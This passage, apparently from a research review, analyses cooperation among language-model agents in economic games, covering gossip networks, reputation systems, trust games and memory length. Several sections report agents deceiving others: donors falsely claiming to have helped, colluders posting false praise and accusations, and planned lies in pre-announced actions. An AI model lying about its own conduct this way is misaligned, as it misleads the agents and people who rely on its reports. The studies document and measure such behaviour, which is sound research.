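Wei and colleagues had first checked all 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy in this game and found 128 that kept cooperation stable even when contributions to the pool grew by only 10%. All 128 require players to contribute when both partners are good, and allow a good player to withhold if even one partner is bad. Stability depends on how players respond to a single bad partner because cheats are rare in a cooperative population, so a group will seldom contain two.

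The researchers then gave the models background on the leading eight norms or told them that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. In both cases, they told the models explicitly that withholding help from a bad player can be acceptable. The models approved of withholding help more often after this, mainly when both partners were bad. When only one was bad, they still approved in a minority of cases.

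## Gossip among agents as a source of reputation

Agents that gossip both judge conduct and rely on one another's judgments. An agent that has just received help, or failed to get it, tells the others, who use the report to decide how to treat the donor later. Zhu and colleagues built such a group, called the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN).

### A comment after every donation

In ALIGN's main test, nine agents running on the same model play a donor game in which the donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs meets once, and each agent decides only four times whether to help. After a turn as donor, an agent's next turn is as recipient.

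The instructions describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and tell it to maximise its own total. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a comment of up to 150 words, which goes into a permanent public log. Later donors can read the whole log before they decide.

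The agents also write short reflections on how to earn more and keep them in memory. Their instructions explain how to look for an equilibrium by asking whether a different action at one step would raise total earnings. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the same agents without gossip.

### When gossip can make helping worthwhile

Zhu and colleagues proved that cooperation breaks down when self-interested agents know which round is last, even if everyone sees every act. They also analyzed games with no known last round. In such games, agents should never help if only the two players see what happened, because no later partner can react. If everyone sees every act, cooperation can last as long as the discount factor is at least c/b. Public gossip can sustain cooperation under the same condition, even though only the recipient sees the act.

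The discount factor is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It plays the same role as the continuation probability. An agent that keeps helping alternates between losing c and gaining b. With a discount factor of γ, this stream is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), starting from a round in which the agent helps. An agent that refuses once, and whom everyone then refuses, gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γb ≥ c, so with b = 5 and c = 1 the discount factor has to be at least 0.2. This threshold assumes that agents always see the record and react to it completely.

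The result depends on recipients telling the truth. In the proof, a recipient's comment doesn't affect its own later payoffs, so it gains nothing by either telling the truth or lying. A recipient that wanted to harm a rival, however, would have a reason to lie.

The strategy in the proof also punishes justified refusals. Donors refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for refusing, so a donor that turns away a reported cheat loses all future help itself. Like the harsher rule in *CoopEval*, this rule is therefore an equilibrium only in the weaker sense that doesn't require the threat to punish to be credible. Donors could fix this by excusing refusals to help a reported cheat, since they can see in the public log who had a bad report at the time.

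### Donations with and without gossip

The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The discount factor was 0.99.

| Model | End unknown, no gossip | End unknown, gossip | End known, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
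| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0 |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in games with no fixed end, and six of the eight models never helped without it. The margins of error for Qwen and Gemini are so wide (±0.24 and ±0.22) that some runs must have ended near full cooperation and others near none. This fits the theory, in which it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to help, even with gossip.

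When the agents knew the end, the four models at the top of the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, almost always refused. GPT-4o Mini still helped nearly every time. LLaMA helped about half the time, although it never did so in this game without gossip. Helping cannot pay in a game with a known end, so these two models must respond to gossip partly for other reasons. (GPT-4o Mini's own rate without gossip is unclear here, because the published row duplicates the one for another game and doesn't fit the donor game's payoffs.)

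The division into reasoning and chat models is rough, since Kimi and Qwen are "Instruct" versions by name. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because Zhu and colleagues ran it with thinking on (Reasoner) and off (Chat). Thinking made little difference in the donor game but mattered more in a prisoner's dilemma in which five agents met in changing pairs and commented on each other. With gossip, the Reasoner always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and the Chat version cooperated 68% of the time. All eight models averaged 65%, with LLaMA at 17% and Gemini at 23%.

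Changing the discount factor in the donor game shows which models follow the incentive. The second column gives the loss from one refusal if every later donor punishes it. The gain from refusing is always 1.

| Discount factor | Loss from one refusal | DeepSeek Reasoner | o4-mini | GPT-4o Mini | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
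| 0.99 | about 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini refused when refusing was worthwhile and mostly helped when it wasn't. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek Reasoner compared the unit it would save now with the help it would lose later. GPT-4o Mini helped regardless of the discount factor, so its 99% result in the main test is weak evidence that it responds to incentives.

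As in Vallinder and Hughes' donor game, high rates of helping don't measure the reward gap, because agents that never read the log could help just as often. When gossip is on, the instructions also include a warning to donors that the recipient will publish a comment for all future agents to see, which could explain some of the increase. By the break-even formula, a reward gap of about 20 points would make helping worthwhile in this game, so donors could be right to help even if later agents reacted only weakly to what they read.

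### A persistent cheat and two colluders

The best evidence that agents use the gossip comes from a test with one agent that always refused to help and never commented on others. Donors helped this agent less and less as the group's encounters with it added up. No pair met twice, so donors could only have learned about its refusals from other agents' comments, which makes their response indirect reciprocity in the strict sense.

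Reputation also served only to punish. The cheat started with no record and lost help as it acquired a bad one. DeepSeek Reasoner helped every partner in the main test, including those not yet mentioned in the log, so a good record earned no extra help. An agent that could return under a new name would therefore escape the punishment.

In a harder test, two colluders always refused to help, praised each other falsely and accused honest agents of refusing. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared the comments with their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't match it. The regular agents could also report what the colluders had done to them.

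The colluders had few chances to help each other, however. Only the recipient comments after a meeting, so if the test kept the rule that no pair meets twice, the log could contain at most one false recommendation. On a real platform, two colluders could trade with each other hundreds of times.

Some agents spread false gossip without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor called Jack for cooperating when he had just refused to help. A Qwen agent condemned Jack for defecting when he had in fact helped, and advised others to withhold help from him. More often, agents commented only mildly on bad conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma with gossip, reasoning models chose a negative tone for 42.6% of the defections they saw, and chat models for 38.2%. Readers can still learn what happened from a neutral comment, but not whether the agent who wrote it disapproved.

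### Donors who can lie about themselves

Zhu and colleagues then let donors publish their own account, true or false, of what they had done, alongside the recipient's comment. This test comes closest of the ALIGN tests to measuring honesty.

| Model | Helped, only recipients report | Helped, donors report too | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
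| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0 | 0.36 |

Cooperation survived in five models and mostly disappeared in the other three. LLaMA helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, which suggests that it nearly always claimed to have helped. Qwen never helped and lied about it in 64% of cases.

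The recipients could still contradict these lies. One Qwen donor expected this, but reasoned that later agents would not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. It therefore refused, saved 1 unit and claimed to have cooperated. But a careful reader of the log would trust the recipient more, because the donor has an obvious motive to lie.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the lying models ended up poorer. An all-Qwen group earned nothing, while each agent in an all-DeepSeek Reasoner group earned 15.4 units after discounting. But this compares whole groups. Honesty benefits an individual agent if it earns more than a liar in the same group would, and the self-report test couldn't check that because it had no mixed groups. The test with colluders did compare honest and dishonest agents side by side, and the honest ones usually did better.

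### Product quality in a market

ALIGN's market has six sellers and six buyers, and no seller meets the same buyer twice. In each round a seller chooses high or low quality, and the buyer orders a customised product, orders a standard one or buys nothing. High quality costs the seller 1 and low quality costs nothing. The buyer pays 3 for a customised product and 1 for a standard one. The table lists the seller's profit first, then the buyer's.

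| Quality | Customised order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality always earns the seller 1 more on the current sale. A customised order is worth 2 more to the seller than a standard one, so high quality can earn the seller more overall only if it leads to enough customised orders later.

Unlike donors, buyers here have a selfish reason to use a seller's record. If a seller delivers high quality with probability p, a customised order is worth 3p to the buyer and a standard one is worth 1 + p, so the customised order is better when p exceeds one half. An agent that predicts what the seller will do and acts only in its own interest will therefore reward sellers with good records.

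| Model | High quality, without → with gossip | Customised orders, without → with gossip | Seller's profit per round, without → with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 11% → 99% | 8% → 95% | 1.06 → 1.91 |
| o4-mini | 82% → 83% | 27% → 72% | 0.72 → 1.61 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 20% → 67% | 1% → 62% | 0.81 → 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 17% → 71% | 19% → 46% | 1.13 → 1.22 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 26% → 99% | 15% → 38% | 1.05 → 0.76 |
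| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% → 35% | 19% → 20% | 1.29 → 1.04 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% → 80% | 1% → 35% | 0.96 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% → 13% | 3% → 0% | 1.06 → 0.87 |

Gossip clearly improved quality in six models, but in the bottom four rows sellers earned less than they had without it. In the clearest example, Kimi, sellers delivered high quality 99% of the time, but buyers placed customised orders only 38% of the time, even though these were plainly the better deal at that level of quality. Buyers therefore got better products at the sellers' expense. Only GPT-4o Mini's fall in profit is clearly larger than the margin of error, but there is no sign in any of the four models that better quality raised sellers' profits.

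With o4-mini, gossip changed how buyers behaved, apparently by persuading them to trust sellers, who made good products with or without it. Good conduct in one setting can be a poor guide to conduct in another. GPT-4o Mini helped in 99% of donations but delivered high quality in only 13% of sales.

Sellers in this market make no claims about their products, so selling a low-quality one is not a lie. The reviews record quality and do not measure truthfulness.

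Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip in a trust game in which the receiver gets triple the amount sent. DeepSeek Reasoner sent nothing without gossip, but with it, senders sent 70% of their money and receivers returned 47% of the tripled sum, which gave both sides a good profit. Kimi and Gemini still sent nothing, even with gossip.

### Agents that choose their partners

ALIGN's donor game pairs agents at random. On many platforms an agent can also stop dealing with someone, and a system called RepuNet adds this option. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested RepuNet with 20 agents on GPT-4o mini in three situations.

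- In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In an energy-saving scheme, agents decide whether to put up with some inconvenience for the good of the community. They talk to one another in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.
- In a trust game, the receiver first proposes how to split the proceeds. If the sender agrees and invests, the money doubles, and the receiver either keeps to the agreed split or breaks it.

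The trust game is a direct test of honesty, because a receiver that takes more than agreed has broken its word.

Agents start without connections. Their reputations and connections then change in these steps:

1. After an encounter, each agent writes a short verdict on the other, with a score from −1 to 1. If it already had an opinion, it revises it. It also writes down how others probably see it.
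2. Each agent decides whether to form or keep a connection with the other.
3. An agent that is pleased or displeased with its partner can tell a third agent, which it chooses from its connections.
4. The listener rates how credible the story is. It considers the speaker's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then revises its own verdict on the absent agent.
5. If the listener has a connection with that agent, it decides whether to cut it. It can't form a new connection on hearsay alone.

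To decide whether to make a cut, the model reads its own character description, the latest events and the verdict, then answers yes or no with a reason. No particular score triggers a cut.

Leaving a cheat avoids the problem of justified refusals, because an agent that cuts the connection need not defect against anybody.

The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined the scheme or completed an investment as agreed, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

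| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In a longer version of the paper, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the prisoner's dilemma experiment with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

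In RepuNet, gossip added only two to four points, within or close to the margin of error, while in ALIGN it made nearly all the difference. This is probably because RepuNet's agents can meet again. Without gossip, a RepuNet agent knows only how others have treated it, so the 90% cooperation in that version rests on direct reciprocity and the choice of partners. ALIGN's agents never meet the same partner twice and can learn about a new one only from others.

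It is less clear which part of the reputation system matters. The version without reputations removes both the agents' verdicts on others and their notes on how others see them, so cooperation may have fallen because agents no longer favoured good partners or because they were no longer reminded of their own image. Ren and colleagues also did not test agents that kept their verdicts but could not cut connections, so the effect of choosing partners remains unknown. Snapshots from one run do show cooperative agents forming dense clusters and leaving defectors at the edge.

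Agents with better reputations cooperated more in all three situations, which confirms that the verdicts matched the agents' conduct. Ren and colleagues do not compare the earnings of agents with good and bad reputations, so this result does not show that good conduct raised an agent's earnings.

They also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive, and they contrast this with people, who are thought to prefer negative gossip. But about 85% of the agents had joined the scheme by the end, so there was mostly good conduct to talk about. Testing whether agents prefer to praise would require comparing how often they mention good and bad acts when both are equally common.

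### The altruistic agents in RepuNet

Zhu and colleagues correctly object that RepuNet starts with altruists. Its instructions describe ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and the other ten as self-interested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions even describe the second group as willing to gain at others' expense.

But the altruists alone can't explain the result. The version without RepuNet had the same ten altruists, and cooperation there still fell to 9%. Even if all ten always cooperated in the full version, the self-interested agents must have cooperated about 86% of the time to bring the average to 93%, assuming that all agents played equally often. If other agents shunned defectors, the defectors may have played less often, which would account for part of the high average.

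The altruists may still have been necessary to get cooperation started. If nobody cooperates at first, every agent gets a bad reputation and there are no good partners to choose. A run with 20 self-interested agents would have settled this, but Ren and colleagues do not report one. ALIGN shows that altruists are not always needed, since all its agents were told to serve only themselves. But ALIGN also described its agents as far-sighted, while RepuNet's descriptions of its self-interested agents stress personal gain and do not mention the long run.

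### Why ALIGN found more cooperation than *CoopEval*

Donors in ALIGN helped 86% of the time on average, about twice the rate of cooperation under reputation in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference comes from the choice of game, since agents in ALIGN's own prisoner's dilemma, a closer match, cooperated 65% of the time on average. The two experiments also differ in group make-up, how much the future counts, the form of the reputation record and the use of reflection, which may explain the rest. Zhu and colleagues tested some of these factors by removing features of ALIGN from the donor game one at a time.

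| Model | Full ALIGN | No equilibrium hint | No reflection | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
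| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The evidence is strongest for an effect of the record's form. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a comment. When the instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, four models did as well as with words or slightly better. Without an agreed meaning, average cooperation fell by half. One o4-mini donor explained its refusal by saying that undefined signals could not secure any help later.

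Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace words. The evidence for that is weaker, because the four models that did worse with agreed signals were within the margins of error. Agents seem to need a record whose meaning they share, and ordinary praise and criticism provide one without explanation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably learned that meaning from human text. In *CoopEval*, agents saw lists of moves without any evaluation, so each had to judge the conduct for itself.

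Reflection mattered much less. Cooperation collapsed in Kimi and Qwen without reflection, but the other six models did about as well or better without it. The equilibrium hint made little difference on average.

The size of future losses may explain some of the gap. An agent that defects once in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point but loses 1.95 if everyone punishes it. The incentive to cooperate is stronger in ALIGN with a discount factor of 0.5, where the loss is 3 and o4-mini helped 97% of the time. This is partly because help in ALIGN is worth five times what the helper gives up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*, and partly because bad comments stay in the log permanently. Still, a higher continuation probability did not raise cooperation in *CoopEval*, so its agents might not have responded to a stronger incentive either.

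Nobody has tested how using a single model in each group affects ALIGN's results. The effect could be large, because copies of one model will tend to read a comment the same way and reach the same conclusion about whether to help, so a model inclined to trust will mostly meet others that are too. *CoopEval* mixed models, and it suggests that a few uncooperative agents may undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. Putting several models into one ALIGN group would test the effect directly, as would adding a short plain-language comment to each partner's record in *CoopEval*.

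## Repeated dealings with the same partner

An agent that keeps the same partner can rely on its own experience instead of a score or gossip. In *CoopEval*, agents cooperated far more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, and in *SODE* two of the five models cooperated much more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Experience can therefore affect how an agent treats its partner, but it is less clear how a broken promise changes that treatment, or whether more experience always helps.

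### What one betrayal should teach

Suppose the sender in a trust game passes $6 of its $10 to the trustee (the receiver), who gets triple that amount, $18. If the trustee returns half, the sender ends up with $13 and the trustee with $9. If the trustee keeps everything, the sender has $4 left and the trustee has $18. The sender gains from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it gets.

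In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which people returned 37.2% on average, so trusting them earns a small profit. They also estimated the returns that 20 language models predict. They showed a model five exchanges between other pairs, prompted it to predict the share a trustee would return, and used the answer to generate five new exchanges. After up to 30 repetitions, the answers reflected the model's prior rather than the first examples. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human figures, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns.

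The statistical model behind this method treats each dollar a trustee receives as a separate decision to return it or keep it. Applied to one partner over several rounds, it gives a simple rule for learning. A sender who starts with the human average and spread should expect

share returned = (6.3 + dollars returned so far) / (17 + dollars received so far)

This starts at 37%. If the trustee keeps all $18 in the first round, the estimate drops to 18%, and the sender should stop sending money. Two later rounds in which the trustee returned half of $18 would lift the estimate above a third again. But a sender that sends nothing never sees those rounds, so one early betrayal can end the relationship even if the partner would have behaved well from then on. (The rule exaggerates how much one round teaches, because a real trustee makes one decision per round and not 18.)

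This ideal sender remembers the betrayal, expects less of the partner and sends less money. A language model may do any one of these without the others. It can ignore a betrayal described in its instructions, or say that it distrusts a partner and cooperate anyway. Experiments that measure only what the model remembers or expects can't show whether a partner earns more by behaving well, because only the amount sent affects the partner's earnings.

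### Forecasts and actions with a fixed partner

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared what models said they would send with what they then sent. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played the sender for six rounds, as a character with assigned traits such as age, income and personality. The trustee was a program that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 each round, or all it had if that was less.

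The models' forecasts of their own trust generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict, even though the researchers had described the trustee's behaviour to them. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose errors stayed flat or fell slightly with the $3 and $5 trustees. At least for these three older models, then, a model's forecast is a weak guide to what it will do a few rounds later.

The measure is the size of the forecasting error, which does not show whether the senders learned from their partner. If the trustee can return only what it received in that round, the best amount to send to the $5 trustee is $2, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. Sending all $10 also brings back $5, a loss of $5. A sender that learned would therefore move towards small amounts with all of these trustees, even the most generous. These programs give a sender no reason to trust more, because they never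 return more to a partner who sends more. A trustee that returned a fixed share of what it received would make a better test.

### Announcements that agents can break

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied honesty by putting five agents in a group for ten rounds and having them announce what they would do before acting. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

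1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their intended actions one after another, and each can see the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent chooses its real action after seeing all the announcements.
4. The agents see everyone's actions and earnings. Each then writes a short assessment of every other player with a trust score from 1 to 5, and gets these notes back when it plans the next round.

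An agent breaks its announcement if its action differs from what it announced. Shi and colleagues count this as a planned lie if the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan.

The groups played six games:

- In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner earns $3 if all order cheap and $2 if all order expensive, but a single diner who orders expensive earns $6.80 and leaves the others with $1.80.
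- In the El Farol bar game, going out pays $10 if fewer than half the players go and loses $5 otherwise. Staying at home pays nothing.
- In the tragedy of the commons, each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and the others get $1 each. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5.
- In the public goods game, players keep or contribute up to five tokens, and the pool grows by half before an equal split.
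- In the weakest link game, each player earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of these lies that were planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
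| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, agents acted against about half of their announcements, and they had planned about four-fifths of those lies. No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. Claude never lied in the weakest link game, where everyone gains from coordinating, but lied in most rounds of the volunteer's dilemma.

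Some of these cases are less clearly lies than others. An agent chooses its action after hearing everyone else's announcements, so it may have meant what it said and then changed its mind. This probably explains GPT-5.2's unplanned deviations in the volunteer's dilemma. The planning step also has the agent state separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. The published instructions for planning, announcing and choosing don't mention later rounds, so an agent has to infer that what it says now might matter later.

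Some agents became more honest with experience. In the diner's dilemma, all Claude agents acted against their announcements in the first round. Only 6% did in the second, though the share later rose to between 12% and 28%. They kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly said so truthfully in advance. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last.

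### Trust scores after a lie

Agents trusted one another less after lies. The sample instructions give an unknown player a starting trust score of 3, which means "uncertain". Claude agents gave one another an average score of 1.00 after the first round of the public goods game, in which all of them had lied, and 4.93 after the first round of the weakest link game, in which none had. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, groups that lied more gave lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.87.

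The score measures cooperation as well as honesty, because its lowest value stands for a player who "will definitely defect/lie". GPT-5.2 agents almost stopped lying in the public goods game, but they contributed almost nothing, and their average score over the whole game was 2.07. Claude agents became honest in the same game and raised their contributions from zero to about two tokens each, and their average score reached 4.19.

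Shi and colleagues did not directly test whether lower trust changed what agents did, and their averages are mixed evidence. Claude's contributions rose alongside its trust scores, as expected if trust affected actions. But Llama agents playing the diner's dilemma among themselves announced expensive orders and then almost always ordered the cheap, cooperative dish. Although these lies helped the others, the agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the minimum, and the low scores had no visible effect on their orders.

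Trust also rose when agents did not treat each other any better. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma, the Claude agents' trust in it increased from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. All five agents ordered the expensive dish in every round. The GPT-5.2 agent had become more predictable, but it earned no more from being trusted, since every agent made $2 a round throughout.

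A fall in an agent's trust in its partner and a change in its behaviour could both follow from the same events in the game. A direct test of whether the trust score affects behaviour would alter the score in the agent's notes and leave the events unchanged. If an agent that finds a 2 in its notes treats the partner no worse than one that finds a 4, the score records the events but does not affect behaviour.

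### Whether liars earned more

As with the self-reports in ALIGN, only mixed groups can show whether lying benefits an individual. Shi and colleagues also ran mixed groups, in which one or two agents used a different model from the rest. In the 36 pairings of model and game where a single such agent announced first, the side that lied more earned more in 16 and less in 17, with three ties. Many of the differences were small, and lying doesn't appear to have been generally profitable.

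Whether the side that lied more also earned more depended on the game. In the tragedy of the commons, it earned more in five of the six pairings, because an agent that announces a small catch and takes a large one gains at the expense of the others unless the lake collapses. In the weakest link game, the more dishonest side earned more in only one pairing.

Llama had the largest losses in the diner's dilemma. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. The Claude agents earned more because Llama often ordered the cheap dish and they did not. They were also more honest, lying in 14% of rounds compared with Llama's 55%, but this was not why they earned more.

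Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in how models interpret announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, orders the cheap meal when others announce they will, and then pays for the others' expensive meals. This doesn't fit the group with Claude well. The earnings imply that Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 52% of rounds and that the Claude agents practically always ordered the expensive one. Since only 14% of Claude's announcements were false, Claude can't have announced the cheap meal in much more than 14% of rounds. Most of Llama's cheap orders must therefore have come when Claude had truthfully announced the expensive meal.

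The gap in earnings persisted for all ten rounds, so Llama's experience did not protect it either. Llama's average trust in the Claude agents still rose from 2.08 in the first half of the game to 3.27 in the second, apparently because they did what they had announced. Llama could have protected its earnings by ordering the expensive dish, which would have earned it $2 a round.

### Longer memories

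Agents in *When Agents Lie* remember past dealings as a score and a sentence or two. An agent can also get the full list of past moves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that a longer list often reduced cooperation, although in principle it should give a better picture of the partner.

Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with the same two or three players throughout. The researchers told each agent that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should maximise its long-run total. Agents could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times. They tested seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B.

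The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and the trust game from *CoopEval*. The trust game pays each player 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. The table gives the cooperation rate averaged over the seven models.

| Rounds visible | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
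| 0 | 43% | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| 10 | 88% | 63% | 59% | 40% |
| 80 | 87% | 51% | 39% | 23% |

Without any memory of earlier rounds, an agent can't reward or punish its partner's past behavior, and cooperation was low in most cases. Two rounds of memory were enough to raise cooperation sharply, but average cooperation fell when agents remembered more.

The effect of a longer history varied widely between models. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 90% or more whenever agents could see at least two rounds. Liu and colleagues call the other 18 "memory cursed". Among these, the drop in cooperation between 2 and 80 visible rounds ranged from 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 85 points for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the trust game. GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation fell from 92% to 21%, accounted for almost all of the decline in the prisoner's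 dilemma. A model's response to a longer history in one game does not reliably predict its response in another. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 98% of the time in the trust game with either history length, but its cooperation fell from 89% to 8% in the traveler's dilemma.

### Why a longer record lowered cooperation

In Liu and colleagues' explanation, one agent defects, perhaps through little more than random variation in the model's output, and the other retaliates. If agents can see only the last two rounds, both defections soon drop out of view, and one cooperative move can restart cooperation. If they can see the last 80, the defections stay in their instructions for 80 rounds, and each further retaliation adds to them. The agents then see a long record of mutual defection and continue it.

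In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's decision depended on how many rounds it could see. With two visible rounds, it reasoned that switching to cooperation might break the pattern and improve its long-term average. With 80, it concluded that its partner always defected and that it should keep defecting too, for a steady 4 points. Its partner, a copy of the same model, presumably followed similar reasoning. Neither agent misread the record, but both kept getting 4 points when they could have had 10. The ideal sender in the $10 game has the same problem, since it stops sending and so never finds out that the partner has improved.

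To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the researchers always showed five models 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced most of those rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares this setup with the ordinary settings.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented good rounds, then 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
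| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

All five models cooperated more with a long good record than with two real rounds alone, which suggests that years of good conduct could earn an agent more cooperation from a regular partner. The invented rounds in that record showed both players cooperating, however, so a model may have been continuing its own apparent habit rather than rewarding its partner. Cooperation also fell to between 11% and 32% when half of the 80 rounds were real, even though the other 40 were all good.

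Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' written reasoning. Words about betrayal, risk and punishment were about as common with 80 visible rounds as with two, but words about trust and mutual benefit became less common, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that long histories weaken the intention to cooperate and do not make models more suspicious. Word counts can't establish whether the intention weakened before cooperation fell, since an agent that has stopped cooperating has less cooperation to write about.

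The same texts show that a model can remember a betrayal without retaliating. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning in some games and still cooperated at high rates. Some of these mentions may concern the option to defect rather than the partner's past actions. Even so, they suggest that mentioning defection is not a reliable sign that a model will defect.

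On average, cooperation fell more with a longer visible history when the models reasoned in writing before choosing. When they gave only their choice, average cooperation across the four games fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 60% with 80. When they reasoned first, it fell from 77% to 50%. The most striking case was Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where reasoning cut cooperation from 100% to 7%. In the public goods game, however, reasoning raised Gemma-3-12B's cooperation from 0% to 53%.

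### A forgiving agent and one with a long memory

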